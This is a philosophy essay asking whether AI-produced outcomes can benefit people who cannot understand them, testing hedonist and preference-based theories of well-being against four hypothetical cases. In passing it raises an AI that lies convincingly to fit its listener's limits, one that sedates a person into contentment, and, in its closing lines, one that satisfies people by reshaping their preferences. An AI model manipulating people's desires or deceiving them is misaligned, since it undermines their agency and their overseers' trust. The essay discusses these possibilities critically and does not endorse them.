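# Whether an Outcome Can Serve People Who Cannot Understand It

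## What is being asked, and four cases to test answers on

Whether an outcome can serve people who cannot understand it is a question in moral and political philosophy. It arises whenever one party acts for another who cannot understand what is happening, as parents do for infants, vets for dogs and guardians for people with advanced dementia. In these cases, other people can understand what is being done and object on behalf of the one who cannot. Artificial intelligence (AI) may remove that safeguard. If an AI system finds a cure or redesigns a tax system, and no human can understand how or why, everyone is in the infant's position on that matter, and it is not obvious that the result still counts as something the system did *for* them.

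In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, published an editorial in the journal *Science*, "A narrowing window to understand AI". According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they think people are losing their understanding of AI in more than one way. AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, so performance can improve while people lose track of what produces it, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. The language AI agents use with one another may also drift away from anything people can interpret, which they call interactional opacity. Meanwhile, AI systems are learning more about people. An assistant that stays with someone for a long time can model that person's preferences and also "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and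 the need for social belonging". Horvitz and West think even partial understanding of AI helps to catch risks early, and they do not ask that anyone understand every parameter. They also fear that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

Six months later, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Post-Comprehensible AI*, on the news site Axios, that the window had in effect closed. His examples include chip layouts that veteran engineers struggle to explain, fusion reactors under AI control, and a 17-million-line machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human fully grasps. He worries about dependence because, by his count, fewer than a thousand people build the most advanced systems, and everyone else has to take their word for what is possible and what is dangerous.

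"Post-comprehensible" covers two different conditions here. Much of VandeHei's list is specialised work that thousands of people understand and billions do not, as was already true of antibiotics and suspension bridges. A patient who cannot follow the pharmacology can ask someone who can. For now, nobody can explain the proof, and the philosophical question becomes hard in this second condition.

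### Benefit, wrong and right

When we say that an outcome serves someone, we may mean up to three things: that it is good for her, that bringing it about did not wrong her, and that the helper had the right to decide. In many ordinary cases, some of these are true and others are not.

A woman in St. Paul, Minnesota, agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found her left ear in worse condition and operated on that one instead. She sued. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Justice Brown accepted that the evidence showed a skilful operation "of a generally beneficial nature", although the patient claimed that it had greatly impaired her hearing. Brown held that if she had not consented, the operation was an assault, even without malice or negligence. A jury should consider the benefit when setting damages, but it did not affect whether the surgeon had wronged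 her. Brown made an exception for emergencies, in which the law treats an unconscious patient as consenting.

A vet can do an animal good without having the right to decide on its treatment. *Communication and consent*, guidance from the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons in Britain, requires a vet to get consent from the client, usually the animal's owner, unless the delay would harm the animal. The vet's view of the best treatment can override the client's wishes only on exceptional welfare grounds. So a vet who cures a dog against the owner's instructions has normally helped the dog without having the right to. The owner has a complaint, but it would be odd to say that the vet wronged the dog. An injured wild animal has no owner to ask, so the vet decides by the animal's best interest. What the animal understands makes no difference in either case.

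A trustee can have the right to decide, do nothing wrong and still leave the beneficiaries poorer, as when a prudent investment fails. Someone can also act without the consent they need and leave the beneficiaries richer. In 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a case about a solicitor and a beneficiary of a family trust who had bought control of a company partly owned by the trust. The trust gained £47,000 and the two men made £75,000. They had acted openly, but without the fully informed consent of all the beneficiaries. The court made them give up their profit but allowed them generous pay for their work.

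People disagree about whether serving someone requires all three. A person who thinks only results matter will say that the surgeon served his patient if he improved her ear, and that her complaint was about something else.

### What a person can fail to understand

She may not understand the means, which is how a result comes about. Carter's *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay on scientific discovery by AI, gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Or she may not understand the reasons, which are why the helper chose this course over another. Carter's example is the chess engine. Grandmasters often cannot explain its best moves, though they can see what it played and who wins.

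Or she may not understand the outcome itself, either what has changed or what is good about the change. Carter worries that AI systems will express their findings in concepts "that do not map onto our own", and insists that this is a separate problem from seeing how the systems work inside. Someone who lacks the concept can see the result and still not understand it.

The difference matters because a person who doesn't understand the means or the reasons can still check the results. If she can't understand the outcome either, she loses that check. Carter suggests a natural limit to this, since "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". That seems right as long as people decide what to deploy, but an AI that ran the laboratory, the factory and the ministry would not need anyone to interpret its discoveries first.

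### Opacity and incomprehensibility

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a person may be unable to follow a piece of reasoning. *Opacity* is a lack of access or tools, and she could follow the reasoning if she had them. *Incomprehensibility* remains even with full access, because the reasoning exceeds what human minds can follow. Rost's example of opacity alone is COMPAS, a simple statistical model that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Defendants could not examine it because its developer claimed it was a trade secret. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither opaque nor incomprehensible, because a diligent reader can work through it, even if it is difficult.

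Research can reduce opacity. Interpretability researchers try to do this by studying what goes on inside AI models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's description of its tools as "a microscope". Such tools only help if the people using them can understand what they show. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that one could in principle convert any AI system into an enormous tree of "if" statements. People could then read the system without understanding it.

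Other writers use these words differently. The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" to discussions of computer simulations, which, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains, involve more relevant steps than a human can follow. Rost would call that incomprehensibility. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a particular knower at a particular time, and calls it "essential" when that knower could never come to know the thing in question; *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) sets out both definitions. Jenna Burrell, whose scheme *Data over dialogue* (2025) adopts, distinguishes deliberate concealment, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human-scale reasoning. Concealment and illiteracy are opacity in Rost's sense, while the mismatch comes close to incomprehensibility.

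The line Rost draws is probably less sharp than it looks. People may be unable to follow a piece of reasoning because it contains steps no human could take, or because it contains too many ordinary ones. If the steps are ordinary, someone may yet find a shorter way to the same conclusion. Rost expects superhuman systems to be incomprehensible as a rule, reasoning that their advantage comes from operations humans cannot perform. That would not hold for a system whose advantage was working faster and for longer.

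*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* defines comprehension as completely understanding an explanation that is 100% accurate. By that standard, hardly any patient comprehends any treatment. People usually need less, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* argues that what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking and what for. The cases below therefore use "cannot follow" in a stronger sense than missing the details: no account these people could take in would let them judge the matter for themselves.

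### Never, not yet, no longer

It also matters whether the person could ever understand. A dog never could. A child being vaccinated does not understand yet, but may be glad of the vaccination at twenty. A man with advanced dementia no longer understands, but he once had views about how he wanted to live and may have written them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* treats the "never competent" and the "formerly competent" separately. Under one standard legal test, the person deciding must reconstruct what the patient would have wanted, which is strange when the patient never had the capacity to form a view. A helper can consider what the child may later think and what the man used to think, but has neither guide for someone who could never understand.

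People faced with incomprehensible AI would be like those who never could understand, but only on that one matter. They would otherwise be competent adults who could ask questions, vote and say no. The infant and the dog can't do these things, so the familiar models of guardianship fit these adults badly.

### The four cases

In all four cases the AI means well and is competent. Real systems may be neither, and an advanced one could tell convincing lies tailored to its listener's limits. The assumption separates the question of whether to trust an AI from the question of whether a trustworthy one could serve people who do not understand it. Rost makes a similar but weaker assumption, that the AI at least attempts to fulfil its mandate, and argues that the problems of governance persist even so. Readers judging the four cases can take the AI's good intentions and competence as given, but the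 people in the cases have no such guarantee.

**The Medicine case.** An AI cures people by means they cannot follow. They do not know what the treatment does in the body or why the AI chose it, and no doctor can tell them. They do know what illness and health are, and they can tell that they are well. So they understand the outcome, but not the means or the reasons. Metformin is a mild version of this case, though Carter stresses that it came out of a long chain of human experiments.

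In the **Institutions case**, an AI reorganises a society, changing who owns what, how courts settle disputes, and how children learn. Daily life is pleasant. People can see that the rules are different and can describe many of them, but they lack the concepts needed to judge the new order's merit, so they cannot say whether it is fair or better than what it replaced. They can see the outcome but do not understand the reasons for it or its value. People with no notion of probability would be in a similar position with an insurance scheme. They would see money go out every year and come back to a few unlucky households, and they might like or resent the arrangement, but they could not tell whether the premiums were fair.

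In the **Unseen benefit** case, an AI secures something valuable that people have no concept of and that never affects their experience. They do not know that anything has happened, and they would not recognise it as a gain if someone pointed it out. An example is hard to give, since anything a reader can picture is something people do have a concept of. The nearest everyday parallel may be a dog whose name somebody enters on a roll of honour. The dog's days go on exactly as before, and people will disagree about whether the entry does anything *for* the dog.

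**The Decline case.** People once understood what the AI was doing and set its aims. They have since lost the ability to understand it, and they now want other things. This could begin with the loss of interest that Horvitz and West describe, although a person who has merely lost interest could still understand if she tried. The people now living under the AI's aims cannot make sense of them. In the simplest version, they are the same people who chose the aims. If the loss takes generations, the later people never chose the aims, so any authority the aims have over them must come from something other than their own past choice.

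### What it is for a life to go well

To know what to do in any of these cases, the AI needs a view of what is good for people as well as good intentions. Philosophers use *well-being* to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it, as distinct from how moral or admirable the life is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* observes, giving money to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. The standard theories fall into three groups. Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse for the person. On the preference-satisfaction view, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out. Some versions count only her idealised preferences, which are what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. On the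 objective-list view, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them.

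## Benefit as how life feels

According to hedonism, an outcome is good for someone if it makes her life feel better than it otherwise would have. A life can feel good to someone who does not understand it, so hedonism gives the simplest reason to think that people could benefit from outcomes they cannot understand. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, traces the traditional form of hedonism to Jeremy Bentham and David Hume.

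### Adding up a life

A hedonist measures how well a life goes by multiplying the strength of each pleasant or unpleasant experience by its duration, counting the unpleasant ones as negative, and adding up the results. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who rejected this view, pictured the total as the area under a curve, with happiness on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick 1974) contains his two discussions of the view, from 1974 and 1989.

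Suppose every waking hour scores between −10 (agony) and +10 (bliss). An AI manages Ana's life. Fourteen of her sixteen waking hours are mildly pleasant, at +3, and two are a little dull, at −1, so her day totals 40. Bea runs her own life. She has six absorbing hours at +6, six ordinary ones at +1, and four hours of worry and paperwork at −3, so her day totals 30. Ana is better off by 10 points a day.

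The sum does not include whether Ana knows why her days go as they do. Understanding can still matter indirectly. If Bea's grasp of her own affairs made each of her twelve good hours one point more pleasant, her total would rise to 42 and pass Ana's. But an AI that gave Ana only the feeling of understanding would do her as much good as one that actually explained things to her, if both added the same number of points.

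Nozick thought that even people who cared only about happiness would care about more than the total amount. Most of us would rather have a life that gets happier than one that gets sadder, even if both contain the same total happiness, and would give up some happiness for the better direction. A hedonist who agrees has to consider how happiness changes over a life as well as how much there is.

Hedonists also disagree about what pleasure is. Felt-quality theories treat it as a kind of feeling, which is good for whoever has it regardless of her attitude to it. Attitudinal theories define it as being pleased *about* something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Fred Feldman as an example of someone who holds that feeling is not essential to pleasure.

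A newborn can experience felt pleasure. Attitudinal pleasure requires slightly more, because a person can be pleased only about something she has in mind. Someone cured by an AI can be pleased that she is well without knowing any pharmacology. Someone who lacks the concepts to judge whether new property rules are fair can't be pleased that they are fair, but she can be pleased that they left her with a garden. So attitudinal hedonism requires a person to grasp the outcome under some description, but not to understand how it came about or why it is good. She need not even be right about it. Feldman has also described a "truth-adjusted" variant, on which pleasure in something true is worth more, but a person can be pleased about something true without being able to explain it.

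### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill thought that adding up the intensity and duration of pleasures left out their quality. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, that one is higher. Mill expected intellectual pleasures to pass this test, which is why he wrote, in a line Nozick quotes, that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". The fool may disagree, but in Mill's view he knows only his own side of the question.

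If Mill is right, understanding can matter again, because Bea's absorbing hours might outweigh any number of Ana's mild ones. Nozick thought nobody had yet adequately formulated the distinction between higher and lower pleasures. He asked how much higher the higher pleasures were and whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh one. He also pointed out that pleasure is still the only thing that matters on this view, even though it comes in grades.

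It is hard to see who could judge between Ana's life and Bea's. If an AI has managed Ana's life since childhood, each woman knows only her own kind of life. Someone who had moved from Bea's kind of life to Ana's would have tried both, but Mill wanted judges who were still capable of enjoying both. He knew that some people begin with noble enthusiasms and sink into idleness, but he thought they had lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they settled for lower ones. By that reasoning, the people in the Decline case are not qualified to judge in favour of the life they now like. This rule is suspiciously convenient for Mill, since it excludes the people most likely to disagree with him.

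The AI is not an obvious judge either. It might predict very accurately how each life would feel, but Mill required a judge to have experienced both, and an AI that has never felt anything has experienced neither. If it did have pleasures, and they were as far above ours as Socrates' are above the fool's, we would be in the fool's position under Mill's test. The best available judge is probably a person who spends a year under the AI's management and a year without it, then compares them. Her report would be some evidence, provided the managed year had not changed what she could enjoy, but it would cover one year rather than a life.

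### The experience machine

Nozick's best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment in which he asks whether you would plug into a machine that gives you experiences you choose. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, come out briefly to pick the next two, and never know while inside that none of it is happening. In the 1989 version, you choose experiences for the rest of your life, and "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy" provide the machines, so that nobody has to stay out to help others.

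Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He argued that we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no fact about whether somebody who has long floated in a tank is brave or kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked, including one that would turn you into whoever you wanted to be and one that would produce any result in the world that you would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us".

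That last complaint applies to Ana, but the others mostly do not, because her garden and her neighbours are real. A person can fail to understand an outcome without being deceived about it. So even if Nozick was right that contact with reality matters, he did not show that benefits are worth less when people cannot understand them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reconstructs the argument as an inference to the best explanation. Most people refuse to plug in, apparently because reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation for why it matters to them in this way is that reality is good for people in itself. Many philosophers treated this argument as decisive for decades, and most still side with Nozick about the machine. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 respondents would not enter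 and 13% would. Of the 967 who answered a question about well-being, 13% favoured hedonism or a similar view.

### What people choose when the question changes

In 2010 Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, reversed the experience machine question. He told undergraduates to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. Different versions gave them different information about their real life, and each version went to 24 students, according to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 13% wanted to leave when real life meant a maximum-security prison, 50% when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and 54% when they were told nothing about it.

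De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this preference status quo bias when it is irrational. Weijers links it to the finding that people value a prospective gain only about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. In one experiment he describes, students received a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. If the same bias makes people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is poor evidence that they care about reality.

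De Brigard's numbers support this less strongly than they seem to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% who chose to leave, without mentioning that they would be leaving for prison. Hardly anyone would give up a pleasant life for that, whatever their philosophy. Among the students who were told nothing about reality, 13 of 24 chose to give up the only life they had known for an unknown one. Status quo bias would have favored staying, so a concern for reality is the obvious explanation, though the group was small.

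Weijers then tried to design a fairer scenario. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a study in which first-year marketing and philosophy students each answered one of seven versions of the scenario. Of the 79 who got Nozick's original, 66 chose reality. About 80 others advised a stranger named Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences had happened in the machine. Of this group, 54.5% thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

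Status quo bias accounts for only part of that shift. In his 2018 talk, Weijers put the gap between Nozick's scenario and Boris's at 40 percentage points. He attributed 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to neutralising the status quo. In an earlier run of the experiment in 2011, neutralising the status quo raised support for the machine from 48% to 60%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

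Some of the reluctance may come from attachment to other people. Weijers offered a cleaned-up version of Nozick's machine to 140 American online workers, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whether or not they accepted, and acceptance rose to 68%. The share choosing pleasure also rose, from 29% to 53%, when the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so taking it does not mean giving up contact with the world.

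Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris's machine life was far more enjoyable than his real one. Someone who thought reality was good for Boris could still recommend the machine if she thought the extra pleasure was worth more. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally happy and gave it to 81 online participants. Seventy-three, or 90%, chose reality for Boris.

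Rowland did not offer the answer "it makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a severe mistake, but the participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the lives were equally good. A more serious problem is that participants lose nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who is 95% sure of hedonism should choose it in case hedonism is false. The result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

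These experiments weaken Nozick's argument but don't refute it. Many people seem to value contact with reality as one good among others, and to be willing to give it up for enough pleasure. If they are right, hedonism is false, but an AI could still compensate them for losing touch with reality. Nozick insisted that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it. Surveys can't refute that claim, but without their support he needs another reason to believe it.

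### Must a benefit be felt?

A hedonist can fall back on the weaker *experience requirement*, the principle that nothing benefits or harms a person unless it affects her experience. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, considers this principle the right motivation for hedonism. One can accept it without being a hedonist, for instance by holding that an experience of real friendship is worth more than an equally pleasant experience of a fake one.

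Even if something must affect how a person's life feels to benefit her, she does not have to notice the benefit. A vaccine is good for a child if it prevents a fever she would otherwise have had. Similarly, an AI that prevented a famine would have done people enormous good even if none of them ever suspected it. The requirement excludes only things that never affect how anyone's life feels.

Bramble argues that something with no effect on a person's experience "does not 'touch' or 'get to' this person" (quoted in Alwood 2023, *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*). Alwood thinks that requiring a benefit to affect experience helps explain the special relation each of us has to our own well-being, and that this requirement may count strongly against several rival theories. It also sensibly implies that the dog whose name is on a roll of honour does not benefit from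 it if the honour never affects the dog's experience.

Nozick asks whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfaction that rested on deceptions they never discovered. Critics would only pretend to admire the art they were proud of, their partner would be unfaithful, and their own children would secretly detest them. If this life felt exactly like one in which the admiration and love were real, the experience requirement would imply that the deception did them no harm. Status quo bias cannot explain why we recoil from such a life, since nobody is being asked to switch lives.

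The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgments distort our reactions to comparisons like this. On their account, we rank the life of a person in an experience machine lower because she contributes nothing to the world, and we mistake that for a judgment about her well-being. This explanation works less well for the betrayed spouse, who may contribute as much as anyone. But ordinary intuitions about such cases are not reliable either. Weijers says people answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience can make their lives go worse, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about being insulted behind their backs.

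The deceived parent or spouse at least wants the love that is missing, whereas people in the Unseen benefit case have no idea of the thing they receive. Someone could therefore reject the experience requirement because of the deception cases and still doubt that the AI in Unseen benefit has given people anything.

### The four cases and the contented sleeper

The Medicine case is easy for a hedonist. The cure benefits people because it spares them pain and gives them more good years, though any unease they feel about not knowing how it works reduces the benefit.

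Judging whether the new order in the Institutions case benefits people requires comparing how pleasant their daily life is with how pleasant it would have been under the old order or some third one. Their reports are useful evidence, because people can say how they feel without the concepts they lack. On this view, fairness affects benefit only through its effects on experience, so if the new order is unjust in a way that makes nobody feel worse, it is not bad for anyone.

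In the Unseen benefit case, the hedonist holds that people receive no benefit. The attitudinal hedonist agrees, because people cannot be pleased about something they have no idea of.

In the Decline case, the aims that people once set do not matter in themselves. The AI should pursue whatever will make people's lives feel best from now on, which may be what they want now, what they used to want, or neither. Losing the ability to understand is bad for them only if it leads to worse experiences, and people who have forgotten what they lost may not miss it.

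Hedonism is hardest to accept when we take its sum literally. Suppose the AI gives Ana a drug that keeps her drowsy and content, at a steady +3, for sixteen hours a day until she dies. Her daily score is now 48, higher than under the AI's ordinary management and much higher than Bea's. By this measure she is better off than she has ever been, even though she does nothing and understands nothing.

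Few people accept this. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants called it a good future that we should want to achieve. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that asking about everyone may invite moral judgments, and that participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting, contrary to the description. These doubts are fair, but only a large bias could reduce majority support to 5%.

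A hedonist can resist in several ways. An attitudinal hedonist will say that if Ana is too drowsy to be pleased about anything, her well-being is zero. That rules out deep sedation, but not a lighter dose that leaves her pleased to be lying there. Mill would call hers a low pleasure, although the judges he relies on to rank pleasures would have to wake from it and remember it clearly. The most common-sense reply is that an active life with friends and interests is more enjoyable than a drugged one. That may be true with the drugs we have, but a capable AI could look for a better drug, and if it found one, the hedonist would have no ground for saying that Ana was worse off. The hedonist could still object that the AI had wronged Ana or had no right to decide for her. But a hedonist who thinks that only results matter could not make that objection, and would have to say that the AI had served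 her.

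## Benefit as getting what one wants, or would want with full information

Unlike a hedonist, someone who holds the preference-satisfaction view can say that the perfect drug leaves Ana worse off, provided she doesn't want to spend her life drowsy and content. People can also get what they want without noticing, so on this view an AI could apparently do them a great deal of good without their understanding any of it.

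### The stranger on the train

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagined meeting a stranger who seemed to have a fatal disease. Parfit feels for him and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. He has got what he wanted all the same. As Heathwood explains in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, a desire counts as fulfilled once the thing desired comes about, whether or not anyone feels fulfilled. (Philosophers call him the stranger on the train because Parfit put him on one in an earlier version of the story.)

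Parfit meant the story as an objection. If every fulfilled desire benefits the person who has it, the cure made Parfit's life go better, and he found that implausible. He suggested counting only desires about one's own life. On this theory, if an exile will never hear from his children again and an avalanche kills one of them, his life goes no worse, because his wish for their safety was about their lives. But if they fail because he brought them up badly, his life does go worse, since he wanted to be a good parent and wasn't one. Being deceived also makes life go worse for someone who wants not to be, so Nozick's deceived parent has lost something even if he never finds out.

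Heathwood thinks this restriction excludes too much. Fans may care about their team as deeply as they care about anything in their own lives, and it seems good for them when the team wins. No solution to Parfit's problem has won general acceptance. But the dispute is about which desires count, and Parfit and Heathwood agree that a person can benefit from something she never hears about.

### Wanting what one cannot conceive

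Parfit did not know about the cure, but he knew what a cure was, so he could want it. People with no concept of probability cannot specifically want fair insurance premiums. They can want not to starve after a fire, and an insurance scheme may fulfil that desire, but the fairness of its premiums fulfils no desire of theirs. The more an AI's achievements depend on concepts people lack, the less of the value of those achievements counts as a benefit to them on this view.

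One repair is to appeal to a more general desire. Most people would say they want whatever is good for them, including things they have never thought of. If that desire counts, any benefit the AI brings them fulfils it.

The view becomes circular because it defines what is good for people by what they want. Suppose an AI gives Ana something, X, that she has no concept of. X is good for her only if it fulfils one of her desires, and the only candidate is her general desire for whatever is good for her. But X fulfils that desire only if X is already good for her, so the desire cannot make X good. We can consistently suppose either that X is good for her or that it isn't, and the same would be true if X were a worthless trinket.

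Ana could want whatever the AI chooses for her. That isn't circular, but any choice would then fulfil her desire, including a dreadful one.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey relies on a person's judgments instead, holding that something is good for her if she would believe it was, once her beliefs were coherent and she had fully considered what it was like. Kelley replies in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* by imagining Felicity, a philosopher who concludes in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She goes on to have a happy marriage, loving children and a successful career, and dies at 85 with her family around her, still convinced. Dorsey's account implies that nothing after graduate school was good for her.

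A more promising substitute is whatever Ana would want if she understood it. This avoids the circularity as long as what she learns doesn't include the supposed fact that X is good for her. Parfit insists on this restriction, holding that a desire theory may appeal only to what people would prefer if they knew all the non-evaluative facts.

### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

The best-known theory of idealised preferences comes from Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*. He imagines an actual person, A, and an idealised version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full knowledge of A's body, psychology and circumstances, and of the laws of nature. Railton then considers what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position. On this theory, whatever would satisfy that informed want is good for A.

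Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. His informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, knows that milk is hard to digest and would make Lonnie's stomach and dehydration worse, while clear fluids would soon help and would even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappetising Lonnie would find clear fluids. Given all this, he would want to want them if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluids, not milk, are good for Lonnie.

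In Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make water good for him. These facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, would want him to drink it, but Lonnie-Plus's wanting it doesn't make it good for him. Because the benefit depends on such facts, Tad, another traveller in the same condition, perks up after drinking water even if he chose it by luck.

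The question has to be about Lonnie's position because A+ may want different things for himself. For instance, A+ has no use for more information because he already has all of it, but he might want A to seek more.

Railton thinks this account captures something people already care about. When someone wonders whether something she wants is really good for her, she usually suspects that she doesn't know enough about it or hasn't thought clearly. Learning that she would still want it with full information would ease that worry. Lonnie doesn't have to become Lonnie-Plus or understand dehydration for the water to do him good.

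### Can the informed self speak for the actual one?

Lonnie-Plus is easy to imagine because he differs from Lonnie only in knowing a few facts about fluids. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable in general because the informed self sometimes has to compare whole lives. She must know what each life is like from the inside, but some lives feel as they do partly because the person living them doesn't know about the others. If an AI has managed Ana's affairs since childhood, being Ana includes never having run one's own life. Someone who also knows vividly what it is to be Bea no longer has Ana's experience, which is much the same problem Mill's judges had.

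Sobel considered letting the informed self live each life in turn, forgetting one before starting the next, and remembering them all at the end. But it is unclear why we should trust the reaction of someone who has just remembered so many lives. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that people need certain character traits to appreciate certain lives, and nobody can have all those traits at once. Someone who could appreciate every life would no longer be much like Ana, so Ana could reasonably ask why that person's wants should determine what is good for her.

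A person's fully informed self may not be sympathetic to her. Sobel suggested that an informed self might regard an ordinary human life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and prefer that it end. If the order in which a person learns things affects what she ends up wanting, she also has many possible informed selves, and they may disagree.

Railton's question is meant to deal with pity and scorn. It asks A+ what he would want if he were about to live A's life, with A's tastes and limits, rather than how he would judge that life from outside. But Railton concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his present desires aside, and compares this to a measuring instrument that disturbs the thing it measures. One could add that A+ must care about A's good, but that would make the definition of "good" circular.

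On disagreement, Railton says that if several options appeal equally to A+, then A has several equally good options. He points out that we often know how someone's desires would change if she learned one more thing. The desires she would have with full information might then be the result of many such small changes, provided their order does not matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". He adds that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well.

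These replies are convincing when the gap between A and A+ is small. We can know that Lonnie should drink water without settling how all possible human lives compare. The replies are much weaker when A cannot understand the reasons, because the series of small changes would have to include new mental powers as well as new beliefs. People would most like to use the theory in these cases, but it is least reliable there.

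Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that Railton's formula has a built-in limit. My informed self cannot sensibly want me to want something that would be irrational for me to want. So there must be some way I could rationally come to want it, which depends on what my informed self could reliably convey to me. The limit is less strict if trusting an adviser counts as a rational way to come to want something. Lonnie could reasonably drink water because a good doctor told him to, without understanding the physiology. If people can trust an AI with a long record of being right in the same way, they could rationally come to want many things they do not understand, as long as they can at least grasp what they are being offered.

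### Wants that fit the circumstances

People's wants also adjust to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the example of Aesop's fox, who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished this adjustment, which happens without a person's awareness, from deliberately training oneself to want less. Philosophers call wants that have adjusted in this unconscious way *adaptive preferences*.

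The economist Amartya Sen thought such preferences made satisfaction a poor guide to deprived people's well-being. He cited a survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although they were among the most deprived people there. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described women in a poor, dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme taught them about nutrition and hygiene, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. They didn't want what they lacked, partly because they didn't know that anyone lived differently.

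Idealised preferences work well in Nussbaum's case, since an informed version of any of these women would want clean water. The fox's case is harder, because the grapes would be good for him even if he can never reach them, yet an informed version of him might then want him to stop wanting them, since the longing only hurts. Railton's formula concerns what the informed self would want A *to want*, which can differ from what it would want A *to have*.

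Someone might also change people's wants on purpose. Parfit imagines offering you a drug that has no pleasant or unpleasant effects of its own, but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he will always supply. If well-being were the sum of fulfilled desires weighted by their strength, he would be doing you a great favour. Parfit thinks that is absurd, and proposes counting only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. On this view, the drug would not benefit you, because you would prefer not to be an addict.

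Heathwood, who defends the sum, doubts that anyone could strongly want the injection, know that it was happening and feel no pleasure. If it is pleasant, he thinks the drug is not much worse than morning coffee. He also considers a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, together with a pill that will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing what you left. Heathwood believes this life would be better for you if it fulfilled more of the desires you would have in it, but he says that he wouldn't take the offer and that refusing does not seem irrational.

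*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues the opposite about a similar pill, that if a happy person prefers to keep her present goals and loved ones, taking it could be worse for her even though she would end up more satisfied. That seems closer to what most people believe. But if present desires matter this much, it is hard to discount those of a fox who has convinced himself that he doesn't want the grapes he can't reach.

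### When the AI can move the target

An AI trained to satisfy people can succeed by changing the world to suit their preferences or by changing their preferences to suit the world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

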